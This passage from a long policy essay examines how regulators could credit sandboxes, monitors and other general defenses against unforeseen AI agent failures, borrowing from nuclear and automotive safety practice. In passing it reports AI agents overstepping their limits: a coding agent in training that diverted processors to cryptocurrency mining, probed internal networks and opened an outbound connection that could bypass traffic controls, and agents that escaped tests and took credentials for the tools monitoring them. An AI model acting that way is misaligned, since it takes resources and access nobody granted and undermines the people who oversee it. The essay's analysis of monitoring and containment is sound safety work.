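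The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a detector only by its accuracy and ignoring how rare the real events are. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this to software that looks for intruders in computer systems and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in its performance.

Recent tests of monitors for AI agents found false-alarm rates far above 0.1 percent. The best detector in *StepShield* (2026), a language model that judged agents' behavior, caught 95.4 percent of rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6 percent of the others. Because 8.1 percent of the test runs were rogue, about 60 percent of its alerts were real. *StepShield* treats that share of rogue runs as realistic, but a company whose agents went rogue that often would soon lose its customers. At the coding company, where rogue sessions are much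 rarer, the same detector would produce about 56,000 false alerts a month and nine or ten real ones.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors that look for agents under an attacker's influence. One detector ranked a hijacked run above a harmless one about 88 percent of the time, but when 2 percent of runs were hijacked, it gave 12 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1 percent were hijacked, only about one alert in 250 would be real. The share of real alerts also depended on the harmless runs. At the 2 percent rate, it was 11.7 percent when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9 percent when they were all hard to tell from attacks. The coding company's customers will make many unusual but harmless requests, so it should expect results closer to the lower figure.

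These detectors looked for a known type of problem. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) comes closer to pure anomaly detection because its detector sets the alarm threshold from trusted runs, without labeled examples of failure. With a threshold that flagged 10 percent of the trusted runs, it caught 63 percent of failures. If 1 percent of runs failed, only 6 percent of its alerts would be real. The paper recommends choosing the threshold based on how many alerts staff can handle, which means accepting some missed failures.

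The company can reduce the number of false alarms and the disruption each one causes. A second detector could examine every alert from the first. If it kept 90 percent of the true alerts and 5 percent of the false ones, staff would see about 8 true alerts and 50 false ones, as long as the two detectors made different mistakes. The company could also choose responses that disrupt little when the alarm is false. A one-minute pause for a slower model to check the session would delay only one customer in 1,000, but waking an engineer for every alert would quickly become intolerable.

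The 90 percent detection rate is the least certain number in the example. The company can measure false alarms on ordinary sessions, but it can measure detection only with failures that people have already imagined. The detector could catch 90 percent of unforeseen failures or only 10 percent. As a rough check, the company could leave out one known type of failure when it tunes the detector, then test whether the detector catches it.

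### Cryptocurrency mining at Alibaba

General security monitoring has caught an act that nobody foresaw. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, a model for coding agents, on Alibaba's cloud. The training partly used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to probe the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

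The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records, it found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The team then found in the logs that the agent had initiated actions its tasks didn't call for. It had diverted processors from training to mining, and in one case it had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone bypass the controls on incoming traffic.

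The agent had acted outside its intended sandbox, and the team says its first warning came from the firewall rather than from its measures of training progress. This is good evidence for having a second, unrelated layer of defense, but weaker evidence that monitoring can detect any kind of failure. Criminals who break into cloud servers often use them to mine cryptocurrency, so the firewall was probably already set up to recognize mining traffic. The surprise was that an AI agent was responsible. Training servers also have fairly regular traffic, which makes odd connections easier to spot than among a million customer sessions.

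The firewall didn't show what caused the violations, so the team needed detailed records to trace them to the agent. The team then sorted the unsafe behaviors, which it had not foreseen, into categories that were in effect named risks. It also created training examples to teach the model to avoid those behaviors.

### How much a second layer adds

Since each defense can miss many failures, engineers usually combine several. The benefit depends on whether the defenses fail for the same reasons. Suppose the sandbox and the monitor each fail to stop 10 percent of harmful acts. If they fail independently, 1 percent of harmful acts will get past both (0.1 × 0.1).

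Now suppose that a fifth of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats both, such as a stolen administrator password. If *p* is the probability that one layer fails and *β* is the fraction of its failures with a shared cause, then:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

= 0.2 × 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.1)² = 0.0264

Both layers now fail together about 2.6 percent of the time, and the shared cause accounts for three-quarters of those failures. The company can lower this rate in several ways.

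| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, a fifth of failures shared | 0.02 + 0.08² | 2.6% |
| A third layer with the same shared weakness | 0.02 + 0.08³ | 2.1% |
| Two layers, a tenth of failures shared | 0.01 + 0.09² | 1.8% |
| A third layer that fails for unrelated reasons | 0.0264 × 0.1 | 0.26% |

Adding a third layer with the same weakness helps very little, and adding more such layers could never bring the figure below 2 percent. Halving the shared fraction works better, even with only two layers. A third layer that fails for unrelated reasons would be best, if the company can find one.

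*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that safeguards rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted part can't defeat every layer. The coding company could have its monitor read network traffic recorded outside the sandbox instead of the agent's own logs. It could use another developer's model to judge the alerts, and give control of the monitor to someone who doesn't run the agents.

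### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

Separate development doesn't guarantee that layers fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested a popular method for making software more reliable. Several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method works well only if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

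Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the experiment, in which researchers ran all of them on a million random cases. Six of the versions never failed, and the worst succeeded more than 99 percent of the time.

At least two programs failed together in 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together in two of those. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, only about 126 cases would have involved more than one failure.

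The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, yet they made some of the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points form a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. About half of all the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

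Like the 27 programs, two monitors built on similar language models could easily share blind spots. A sandbox and a monitor probably share fewer because they do different jobs, whereas the programs all did the same one.

Some supporters of the method criticized the study. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses these critics of making inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson had warned that the result might not extend to other programs, and that it didn't show the method to be useless. Their data support that last point. The average program failed about 700 times in a million, but the average pair failed together only about 13 times. Adding a second program therefore made undetected failures at least 50 times rarer, although they would have been about 1,900 times rarer if the programs had failed independently.

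### Can another layer make things worse?

A shared weakness reduces the benefit of an extra layer but needn't eliminate it. Sagan (2004) argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra protection can even increase danger. After September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned that this could backfire in three ways. A new guard might be a saboteur who can defeat the other defenses from inside. Guards might become less careful because they rely on each other. And managers who feel safer might take greater risks.

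The coding company's monitor could cause similar problems. It needs access to a lot of data, so an attacker might gain more by taking control of it than by taking control of an agent. The company's engineers would also have to configure and update another complicated program, which might interact with the other defenses in ways they don't expect.

A reviewer's complacency could cancel the benefit of a monitor even if the monitor works as designed. Suppose a human reviewer catches 90 percent of dangerous changes, and the company adds a monitor that catches 60 percent of those she misses. If she stays as careful as before, the share of dangerous changes that gets through falls from 10 percent to 4 percent. If she relaxes and catches only 70 percent, it rises to 12 percent.

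Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about a common failure. Such a simulation can show that an extra guard could do harm, but not how often that happens in practice. The worry about complacency applies more to reviewers than to sandboxes and budgets. A sandbox blocks the same addresses with or without a monitor, unless the company loosens the sandbox because it believes the monitor makes that safe.

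### Containment and detection

Supporters of layered defenses can accept most of this, since they don't expect any single layer to be reliable. Bengio and colleagues compare AI safeguards to measures against infectious disease. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing all fail sometimes, but together they can substantially reduce infections. In the same way, they expect that when one AI safeguard misses a problem, another will usually stop it. They say layered defenses can reduce "some unexpected risks", but expect them to help less with broad effects on society, such as job losses.

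We can't tell from the comparison how much protection AI developers get from layers, and Bengio and colleagues don't estimate it. But with the figures used above, even two layers with a shared weakness fail about a quarter as often as one alone. Sagan's warning is a good reason to choose layers carefully and check how people behave around them, but not to rely on a single imperfect defense.

Another disagreement is about which layers need the most work. Verma (2026) wrote *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit. She says that AI developers moved quickly to lock down their systems after agents escaped from tests in the summer of 2026, but that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with AI's capabilities. She considers detection necessary for both containment and control.

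The high false-alarm rates in recent tests support her concern. Better detection would also make containment more reliable, since a company can't repair a gap in its sandbox if it doesn't know that an agent has used it. But detection can't replace containment when a failure is too fast for people to stop, unless the coding company lets its monitor cut off agents automatically. At the false-alarm rate in the example, automatic cutoffs would interrupt about a thousand harmless sessions a month.

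## How can a rule give credit to a defense that names no hazard?

The coding company's sandbox and monitor are imperfect, but they can reduce harm from failures nobody has listed. A rule can credit them only if it gives inspectors something to check besides whether a control matches a named risk. Regulators and engineers have used at least five methods for this, mostly in nuclear power and self-driving vehicles.

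### Layers required whatever the analysis shows

A rule can require certain layers of defense in every system. Large American reactors must have a containment building and an emergency plan, even if their owners think a severe accident is very unlikely. An inspector checks that each layer exists and works, and the owner can't use a favorable risk calculation to avoid the requirement.

Nuclear engineers have argued about whether this makes sense. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which advises the NRC, took up the question in *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999). An attached paper by committee fellow Sorensen and three committee members describes two views.

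On the structuralist view, layers are fundamental. Designers repeatedly ask what would happen if a given barrier failed, and the regulations record the answers. Risk analysis only measures how well the layers work. On the rationalist view, the regulator sets numerical safety goals, analysts calculate whether a plant meets them, and engineers add layers to compensate for the remaining uncertainty in the analysis.

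The two views can lead to different reactor designs. Suppose the goal is no more than one large early release of radioactive material in 100,000 years of operation, and analysts estimate that a plant's core would melt once in a million years. The plant would meet the goal even if every meltdown caused a release. ACRS acknowledged that a rationalist could conceivably accept a plant with no containment. A structuralist would still require containment, because the analysts might have missed a way for the core to melt. Similarly, a rationalist might let the coding company drop its sandbox if the company calculated that the agent almost never misbehaved.

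Sorensen and colleagues proposed a compromise that applied the structuralist view to a plant's overall safety goals and the rationalist view to its individual systems. The regulator would set separate goals for preventing meltdowns and for containing them, so that a plant couldn't rely on prevention alone. For individual systems, engineers would add layers of defense only where the analysis was uncertain. If the analysis left something out, the regulator would prescribe a layer even though nobody could calculate its benefit. For example, fire analyses of the time estimated the damage to cables but ignored the effect of smoke on equipment, so the regulator would require measures against smoke.

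They expected the rationalist view to eventually provide the better foundation, once models could handle most of the important phenomena. AI developers are much further from that point than nuclear engineers were in 1999, so the structuralist view probably suits them better for now. In *Chasing the Black Swan*, Jones (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about British nuclear warheads. He considers independent layers the best practical protection against dangers nobody could know about, but he keeps numerical risk assessment because society wants to know how large the risk is.

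American practice now combines the two views. In March 2026, the NRC added a regulation for new reactors licensed under a new framework. It requires defense in depth to compensate for uncertainties, which is the rationalist reason for it. It also includes a structuralist requirement that, for events beyond the standard design accidents, the safety analysis not rely exclusively on one feature, human action or program, "no matter how robust".

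A rule that the NRC proposed in July 2026 would give estimated frequencies more influence. Under the draft guidance described in ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), events expected at least once in 10,000 reactor-years would get a traditional, cautious analysis. For rarer events, down to once in a million reactor-years, analysts could use realistic assumptions but would still have to show adequate defense in depth. They wouldn't have to evaluate events rarer than that unless another regulation required it. An unanticipated event has no estimated frequency, so only layers of defense that apply regardless of frequency would protect against it.

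For the coding company, a rule of this kind might read:

> An agent must run code in an environment that blocks unapproved connections by default. A monitor and a stop control must both work from outside that environment. The company may not remove any of these safeguards on the grounds that it estimates the risk to be low.

The inspector could try a blocked address, switch off the agent's own logs to see whether the monitor still works, and press the stop button. Judging whether the layers are good enough is harder. The July proposal would let plant owners approve more of their own modifications if they document and justify how they maintain defense in depth. ACRS found little guidance on how to judge those justifications and advised the NRC to audit the early ones. The NRC may have less time for such work. According to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*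 (2026), agency staff recommended changes that could cut direct inspection hours at power plants by 38 percent.

A company could abuse the rule by installing a weak product that barely qualifies as a sandbox. The rule may also require the wrong layer for a new technology. The draft guidance treats compliance with the older reactor regulations as enough to provide adequate defense in depth. ACRS accepts this for large conventional reactors but doubts it for new designs, because the regulations reflect experience with conventional ones. Similarly, a rule written after the agent escapes of 2026 could require excellent network isolation but do nothing about a chatbot that flatters its users.

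Governments can also remove such requirements. The NRC requires designers of new reactors to assess the impact of a large airliner, but in December 2025 it proposed an end date for that rule (American Nuclear Society, *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) has questioned whether the agency adequately evaluated the cumulative safety effects of its recent changes.

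### Preparing for a condition without knowing its cause

In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. An instrument indicated too much water, so the operators reduced the emergency supply. About half the core melted.

Emergency procedures at the time were organized by event. Operators had to identify the event before they could choose the right instructions, and a wrong diagnosis could lead them to the wrong ones. After the accident, the NRC required plants to write procedures that also worked from symptoms. Operators now check a short list of safety functions, such as whether the nuclear reaction has stopped and whether heat is leaving the core. If one is failing, they try to restore it even if they don't yet know why.

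The 2011 accident at Fukushima, in Japan, led the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to apply the same idea to equipment. The plant lost all alternating-current power and then could not cool its reactor cores, which the NRC says led to core damage. According to the NRC, an earlier American rule on power failures had assumed that only one reactor at a site would be affected, but several lost power at Fukushima. Power Magazine reports that in March 2012 the NRC ordered plants to prepare to cope indefinitely without their installed power sources. The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) turned its orders into a general regulation, 10 CFR 50.155.

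The regulation requires plant owners to assume that the plant has lost all alternating-current power and, at the same time, normal access to the body of water or other place where it sends its heat. Owners must still be able to cool the reactor cores and used fuel and maintain containment across the whole site, with outside help if necessary. They must also plan for losing large areas of the plant to explosions or fire. Inspectors can check whether the backup pumps have enough capacity and protected storage, and whether staff have trained to use them, without settling which flood or earthquake might cause the emergency.

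The NRC had not amended the regulation by 10 July 2026, according to *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events* in the eCFR, a continuously updated copy of the federal rules. The regulation will probably survive, because it isn't among the major changes in the NRC's July proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, or among those that Hale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, lists for a second proposal in September. The final rules could differ, however. In August 2026, the NRC estimated that it would publish the final version of the July proposal in December.

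The regulation is meant for events worse than those the plant was designed to withstand, but the eCFR text requires reasonable protection of the backup equipment only against natural events as severe as those in the original design. A flood much higher than the plant was designed for could ruin the main pumps and the backups together.

The coding company could prepare for a situation where its agents are acting outside their instructions and nobody knows why. A rule might give it 10 minutes to stop every session and cancel every credential. The company would also have to preserve the records and restore customers' data from copies that the agents can't reach. An inspector could test this with an unannounced drill.

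Staff could also work from symptoms. They would check whether agents are connecting only to approved addresses, whether only its owner is using each credential, and whether the logs are complete. If any check fails, they would cut off the agents involved before looking for the cause. At OpenAI in June 2026, staff traced an alert to a hacking test and let the test continue. Under a symptom-based procedure, they would have cut off the agents even after finding the source, because the agents were still moving around a network they weren't supposed to use.

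A company could satisfy such a rule with little effort by choosing an easy condition to prepare for, such as a single runaway agent, much as the older power rule was based on trouble at only one reactor. The rule should therefore specify that all agents may fail at once and that the usual administrator account may not work. Even then, the company would be prepared only for failures that show up as a lost function. If its agents slowly introduced subtle flaws into customers' code, every item on the staff's checklist could look normal.

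### Safety margins

Engineers have long made structures stronger than their calculations require. If the heaviest expected load on a cable is 10 tonnes, a safety factor of three means the cable must hold 30 tonnes. Probabilistic design instead aims for a chosen probability of failure. Doorn and Hansson (2011), two philosophers of technology, asked in *Should Probabilistic Design Replace Safety Factors?* whether the newer method makes the older one unnecessary.

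Suppose the heaviest load in a year averages 10 tonnes, and the strength of cables varies a little from one to the next. Both vary according to a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 tonne. For a one-in-a-million chance that the cable breaks in a given year, the average strength must exceed the average load by 4.75 combined standard deviations:

Strength = 10 + 4.75 × √(1² + 1²) ≈ 16.7 tonnes

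Now suppose that a form of corrosion unknown to the designers removes 40 percent of the strength.

| | Probabilistic design | Safety factor of three |
|---|---|---|
| Strength when new | 16.7 tonnes | 30 tonnes |
| Strength after corrosion | 10 tonnes | 18 tonnes |
| Chance of breaking in a year, after corrosion | About 1 in 2 | Far below 1 in a million |

The probabilistic design was correct for the dangers its designers included. The safety factor also helped with corrosion, which they had left out, without anyone having to predict it. But the stronger cable costs more, and if the corrosion never occurs, the extra strength may be wasted. An engineer also can't use a safety factor to identify which of a crane's many parts most needs improvement.

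Doorn and Hansson conclude that probabilistic analysis and safety factors complement each other. Probabilistic analysis is good for setting priorities and comparing measures. Safety factors can protect against failures that nobody can assign a meaningful probability, including those caused by unknown mechanisms or mistakes in the underlying theory.

Nuclear regulations use margins in a similar way. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Going Beyond the 'Design-Basis Event'* quotes a requirement to design for the worst natural events in the historical record, plus a margin because the records are short and inaccurate. But the margin may not be enough if the underlying estimate is poor. The center reports that Fukushima's designers were too optimistic in choosing which tsunami to plan for and did not fully consider the historical record.

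The coding company could apply safety margins to its budgets. If a customer can recover comfortably from losing 120 files, a factor of three gives a limit of 40 deletions per session. The inspector only has to check the basis for the 120-file figure and confirm that the agent can't exceed 40 deletions.

A sandbox needs a different kind of margin, because an attacker's skill can't be measured in a unit like tonnes. The company could test the sandbox with the strongest model it can obtain, even if its own agent is weaker, and give that model ten times as long as a normal session. This would leave some room for faster progress than the company expects. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, which would have used up a small margin immediately.

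People may be tempted to treat a margin as spare capacity. A manager who knows that the deletion limit is cautious may raise it to 100 for an important customer. People can also claim a margin that doesn't exist. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, described how officials claimed a safety factor of three after hot gas burned a third of the way through a rubber seal on an earlier flight. Feynman objected that the designers had never intended the seal to burn at all, so the damage was a sign that something was wrong. Similarly, if the company's agent gets halfway out of its sandbox, the company should treat that as a sign of a fault, not as evidence of a safety factor of two.

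A numerical margin also does little when one act, such as emailing a customer's secrets, can cause most of the harm.

### Making the unknown a required category

A standard can require developers to look for unknown dangers and show their progress. ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers harm that can occur even when no part has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still mistake a white truck for the sky.

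The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas, which also work for the coding agent.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the agent edits a file in its workspace | Area 2: the agent installs malware published under an invented package name |
| Unknown | Area 4: the agent does something odd but harmless that nobody has seen | Area 3: the agent emails a customer's secrets to a stranger before anyone has thought of this |

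The developer must show that the remaining risk from both hazardous areas is acceptably low. It can test known hazardous scenarios directly and change the design. It has to search for unknown ones, for instance by driving in varied conditions or running random combinations in a simulator. Each one it finds moves from area 3 to area 2, where the developer can add a targeted control.

An inspector can check how much the developer has explored, using simple statistics. If hazardous surprises occur in a fraction *r* of sessions, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent sessions is:

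(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

The company would need about 30,000 sessions without a hazardous surprise to say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below one in 10,000 sessions. But its customers run a million sessions a month, so a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 100 hazardous surprises a month. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need about three million sessions without a surprise, and it might have to start again whenever it changed the model.

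The company can also learn from harmless surprises. A method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates the chance of seeing a new kind of event from the number of kinds seen exactly once. If reviewers study 20,000 sessions closely and find 12 kinds of odd behavior that each occurred once, the estimated chance that the next session contains an unrecorded kind is 12 in 20,000, or 0.06 percent. At a million sessions a month, that would initially be about 20 such sessions a day. Most would probably be harmless, but the company could hardly describe its list as complete.

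UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles first published in 2020, adds a way to keep learning after release. The developer submits a safety case to independent assessment and chooses indicators that show when a claim in it is false, even if nobody gets hurt. If the coding company claims that its agents contact only approved addresses, a single connection to any other address disproves the claim. Even a harmless email to a stranger would therefore count as a defect in the safety case, and the company would have to find out what it had overlooked.

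A similar rule for AI could require the company to explore a stated number of varied sessions, report every new kind of behavior, and keep a row for unlisted failures in its table. That row could contain a reserve based on experience, such as the multiples that Benjamin and colleagues suggest for new technology. A general-purpose defense could then receive credit for reducing the reserve.

The easiest way for a company to cheat is to review sessions that are unlikely to contain surprises. Thirty thousand sessions of routine website repairs would probably contain few, and hurried reviewers would miss some of those. An inspector should therefore be suspicious of a company that reports no surprises. She could choose some of the sessions herself and plant a few oddities in them to see how many the reviewers notice.

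### Tracing controls to unsafe states

The devices so far add something to the trace table or work alongside it. A developer can also keep the table but change what its rows name. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method that does this, called system-theoretic process analysis (STPA).

Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as injuries or destroyed data. They then list the states of the system that could lead to a loss if outside conditions were bad enough. Leveson calls these states hazards, but "unsafe states" avoids confusion with the ISO/IEC definition. For each state, the analysts write a constraint on the system, such as "the agent must not act outside its assigned workspace". They can also write a constraint that applies if the first one fails, such as "the company must detect and stop the agent within a minute", which makes monitoring part of the method.

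Next, the analysts map who or what controls each part of the system, including people and software. They look for commands that would break a constraint. A command can be dangerous because a controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time (for example, a stop command that arrives an hour late), or keeps it in force for too long or too short a time. Finally, they ask what could lead to each of these cases.

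The coding company could use a table like this one.

| Unsafe state | Possible losses | Controls | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts outside its workspace | Harm to strangers, leaked secrets | Sandbox, narrow permissions | A capable model spends several days trying to get out |
| The agent has access that its task doesn't need | Lost or stolen customer data | Narrow permissions, credentials that soon expire | An inspector checks which keys 50 random sessions could use |
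| Unreviewed code runs on a customer's live system | Lost data, break-ins by attackers | Code review, no right to release code | An inspector tries to release code without approval |
| Staff can't see or stop what the agent is doing | Any of these losses, for longer | Monitor and stop control outside the sandbox | An inspector switches off the agent's own logs and starts a drill |

This keeps most of the advantages of traceability. An inspector can still look for empty cells and test each claim, but the company doesn't have to predict why an agent would leave its workspace. The agent could be confused, hijacked or trying to get around an impossible task.

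Naming the state also helps the sandbox meet the rules that chemical engineers use. It failed the specificity requirement because it limits damage from many kinds of event. If the event is "the agent leaves its workspace", the sandbox would meet that requirement, because its whole purpose is to prevent that event. It would also meet the requirement for a tenfold reduction in risk if it stopped nine out of ten attempts that would otherwise succeed.

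The severity of an unsafe state remains hard to estimate. Nuclear regulators avoid part of this problem by setting goals for the frequency of core melts as well as for deaths. The coding company's regulator could likewise limit how often agents leave their workspaces, whatever they do afterwards.

The method still requires somebody to think of the unsafe states in advance, and some harms can occur without any of them. Some states are also hard to define. An inspector can establish whether an agent contacted an unapproved address much more easily than whether it manipulated its user.

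A company could abuse the method by drawing the boundary too widely. If it defined the whole internet as the agent's workspace, the agent could email strangers without leaving it. The rule should require the company to justify each address, tool and credential inside the workspace, and an inspector should question any that the agent doesn't need for its tasks.

### What stops a developer from claiming credit for everything?

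The main objection is that a category for unforeseen failures could become a catch-all. The coding company could list staff training, a monthly safety newsletter and its sandbox as protection against the unknown and ask for credit for each. No inspector could prove that the newsletter would be useless in a failure nobody has imagined.

Nuclear engineers have had a version of this problem. In its 1999 letter, ACRS complained of "arbitrary appeals to defense in depth", which regulators had used to avoid changes that risk analysis seemed to support. It blamed such concerns for delaying new limits on leaks from steam generator tubes and rules on software-based controls. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) reports that Kress, one of Sorensen's co-authors, had already pointed out that the idea seemed to cover just about everything the NRC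 did. The nuclear regulators were asking for too much protection, while an AI company would be claiming too much credit, but the category has no clear limit in either case.

ACRS wanted engineers to show, as quantitatively as possible, that each layer was necessary and how much of it was enough. Drouin and colleagues describe another suggestion, from a meeting in 2000, to require some elements of defense in depth in every case and let others vary with the uncertainty. An AI rule could similarly limit credit to a few kinds of defense, such as isolation, capability limits and monitoring, and base the credit for each on test results.

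An outside tester could prepare 40 failures, keep them secret from the developer, and run them in a copy of the developer's system. They might include hidden instructions in a customer's file, a faulty tool, and an agent that the tester has told to misbehave. Suppose the sandbox by itself contains 14 of the 40 failures, or 35 percent. With so few tests, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 21 to 52 percent.

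In the earlier example, targeted controls left $24,000 a year in losses, and the sandbox cost $5,000. Reducing those losses by 35 percent would be worth $8,400. A 21 percent reduction would be worth about $5,000, so a cautious assessor would find the sandbox barely worth its cost. Treating each failure as equally costly is a large simplification, but it lets assessors replace an argument about unknown failures with an estimate that better tests can improve.

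The tester should also run ordinary tasks, because a sandbox that blocked everything would pass every test and be useless to customers. She also needs new failures each time, because once the company has seen a failure, it can add a control for it and pass the same test without being better prepared for anything else.

The bigger weakness is that these failures surprise the company but not the tester. They imitate dangers known elsewhere, and a danger unknown to everyone could be harder to contain. A tester with plenty of time and freedom might reduce this weakness. Jones describes a group at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment that keeps looking for the unexpected in its warheads after they pass the normal reviews. He concedes that managers could see the work as "untargeted, unproductive and non-cost-effective".

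**Response times for unexplained alerts.** A rule could require staff to pause an agent if they can't explain an alert within a set time, as OpenAI now does after 30 minutes for some of its most severe alerts. An inspector could cause a harmless but strange event without warning and time the response. Together with a capability limit, this puts a ceiling on some kinds of harm:

Greatest harm = number of agents × hourly limit per agent × (time to detect + time to respond)

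If each agent can delete 20 files an hour, and detection takes 15 minutes and the response another 30, then one agent can delete at most 15 files before it stops. A thousand agents could delete 15,000.

A company could improve its response times by making its monitor less sensitive, since staff would then have fewer alerts to explain. The inspector should therefore count the planted events that cause no alert. Pausing agents for false alarms would disrupt customers fairly little. With 1,000 false alarms a month and a half-hour pause for each, customers would lose 500 hours spread over a million sessions.

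**Evidence that layers are independent.** Drouin's *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public* uses pumps to explain redundancy, independence and diversity. Pumps are redundant if there is more than one, independent if they have separate pipes and stand in separate compartments, and diverse if one runs on electricity and another on steam. By this standard, two monitors based on the same language model are redundant but not diverse.

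The company could list everything its layers of defense share, including passwords, servers, suppliers, models and staff. A tester could then take over one layer and see whether the others still work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that later caught them, the kind of connection this test should find.

Nobody can prove complete independence, as the 27 programs with shared mistakes showed. An assessor could assume that layers share at least a tenth of their failures, and a larger share unless the company has evidence against it. With the earlier figures, the assessor would then assume that two layers fail together 1.8 percent of the time instead of 1 percent.

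The newsletter would earn no credit in any of these tests, and neither would some measures that deserve it. Good training may well help staff notice strange behavior sooner, but a test would show its value only indirectly, through faster responses. The tests would also be harder for a small coding company to afford than for a large developer. A regulator could reduce the cost by testing a widely used sandbox once, then checking only how each company configures it.

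### What AI rules already contain

Current AI rules use parts of all five devices, but usually without the details that would let an inspector check them.

| Device | Closest provision | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Required layers | The EU Code of Practice requires sandboxes and intrusion detection, or equivalents | These mainly protect model weights, not a customer whose agent goes wrong |
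| Preparing for a condition | Article 14 of the AI Act requires a way to stop high-risk systems. NIST recommends plans for recovering from unknown risks | Article 14 sets no response time, and NIST's framework is voluntary |
| Safety margins | The EU Code requires an allowance for uncertainty when a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable | A minimum size or a method of calculation |
| The unknown as a category | The EU Code requires open-ended tests, and NIST recommends tracking unanticipated risks | A measure of how thoroughly the developer has looked |
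| Unsafe states | "Loss of control" in the EU Code and "evading control" in California's law | More specific states, such as leaving an assigned workspace. California's law also covers only catastrophic harm |

Guidelines and technical standards could fill some of these gaps for high-risk systems without a rewrite of the AI Act. The European Commission could state in its guidelines that a measure is "targeted" if it addresses an unsafe state, and the standards could describe how to test the measure. The applicant-ranking company could then list "acts outside its workspace" as the unsafe state its sandbox addresses and give the inspector the results of an escape test.
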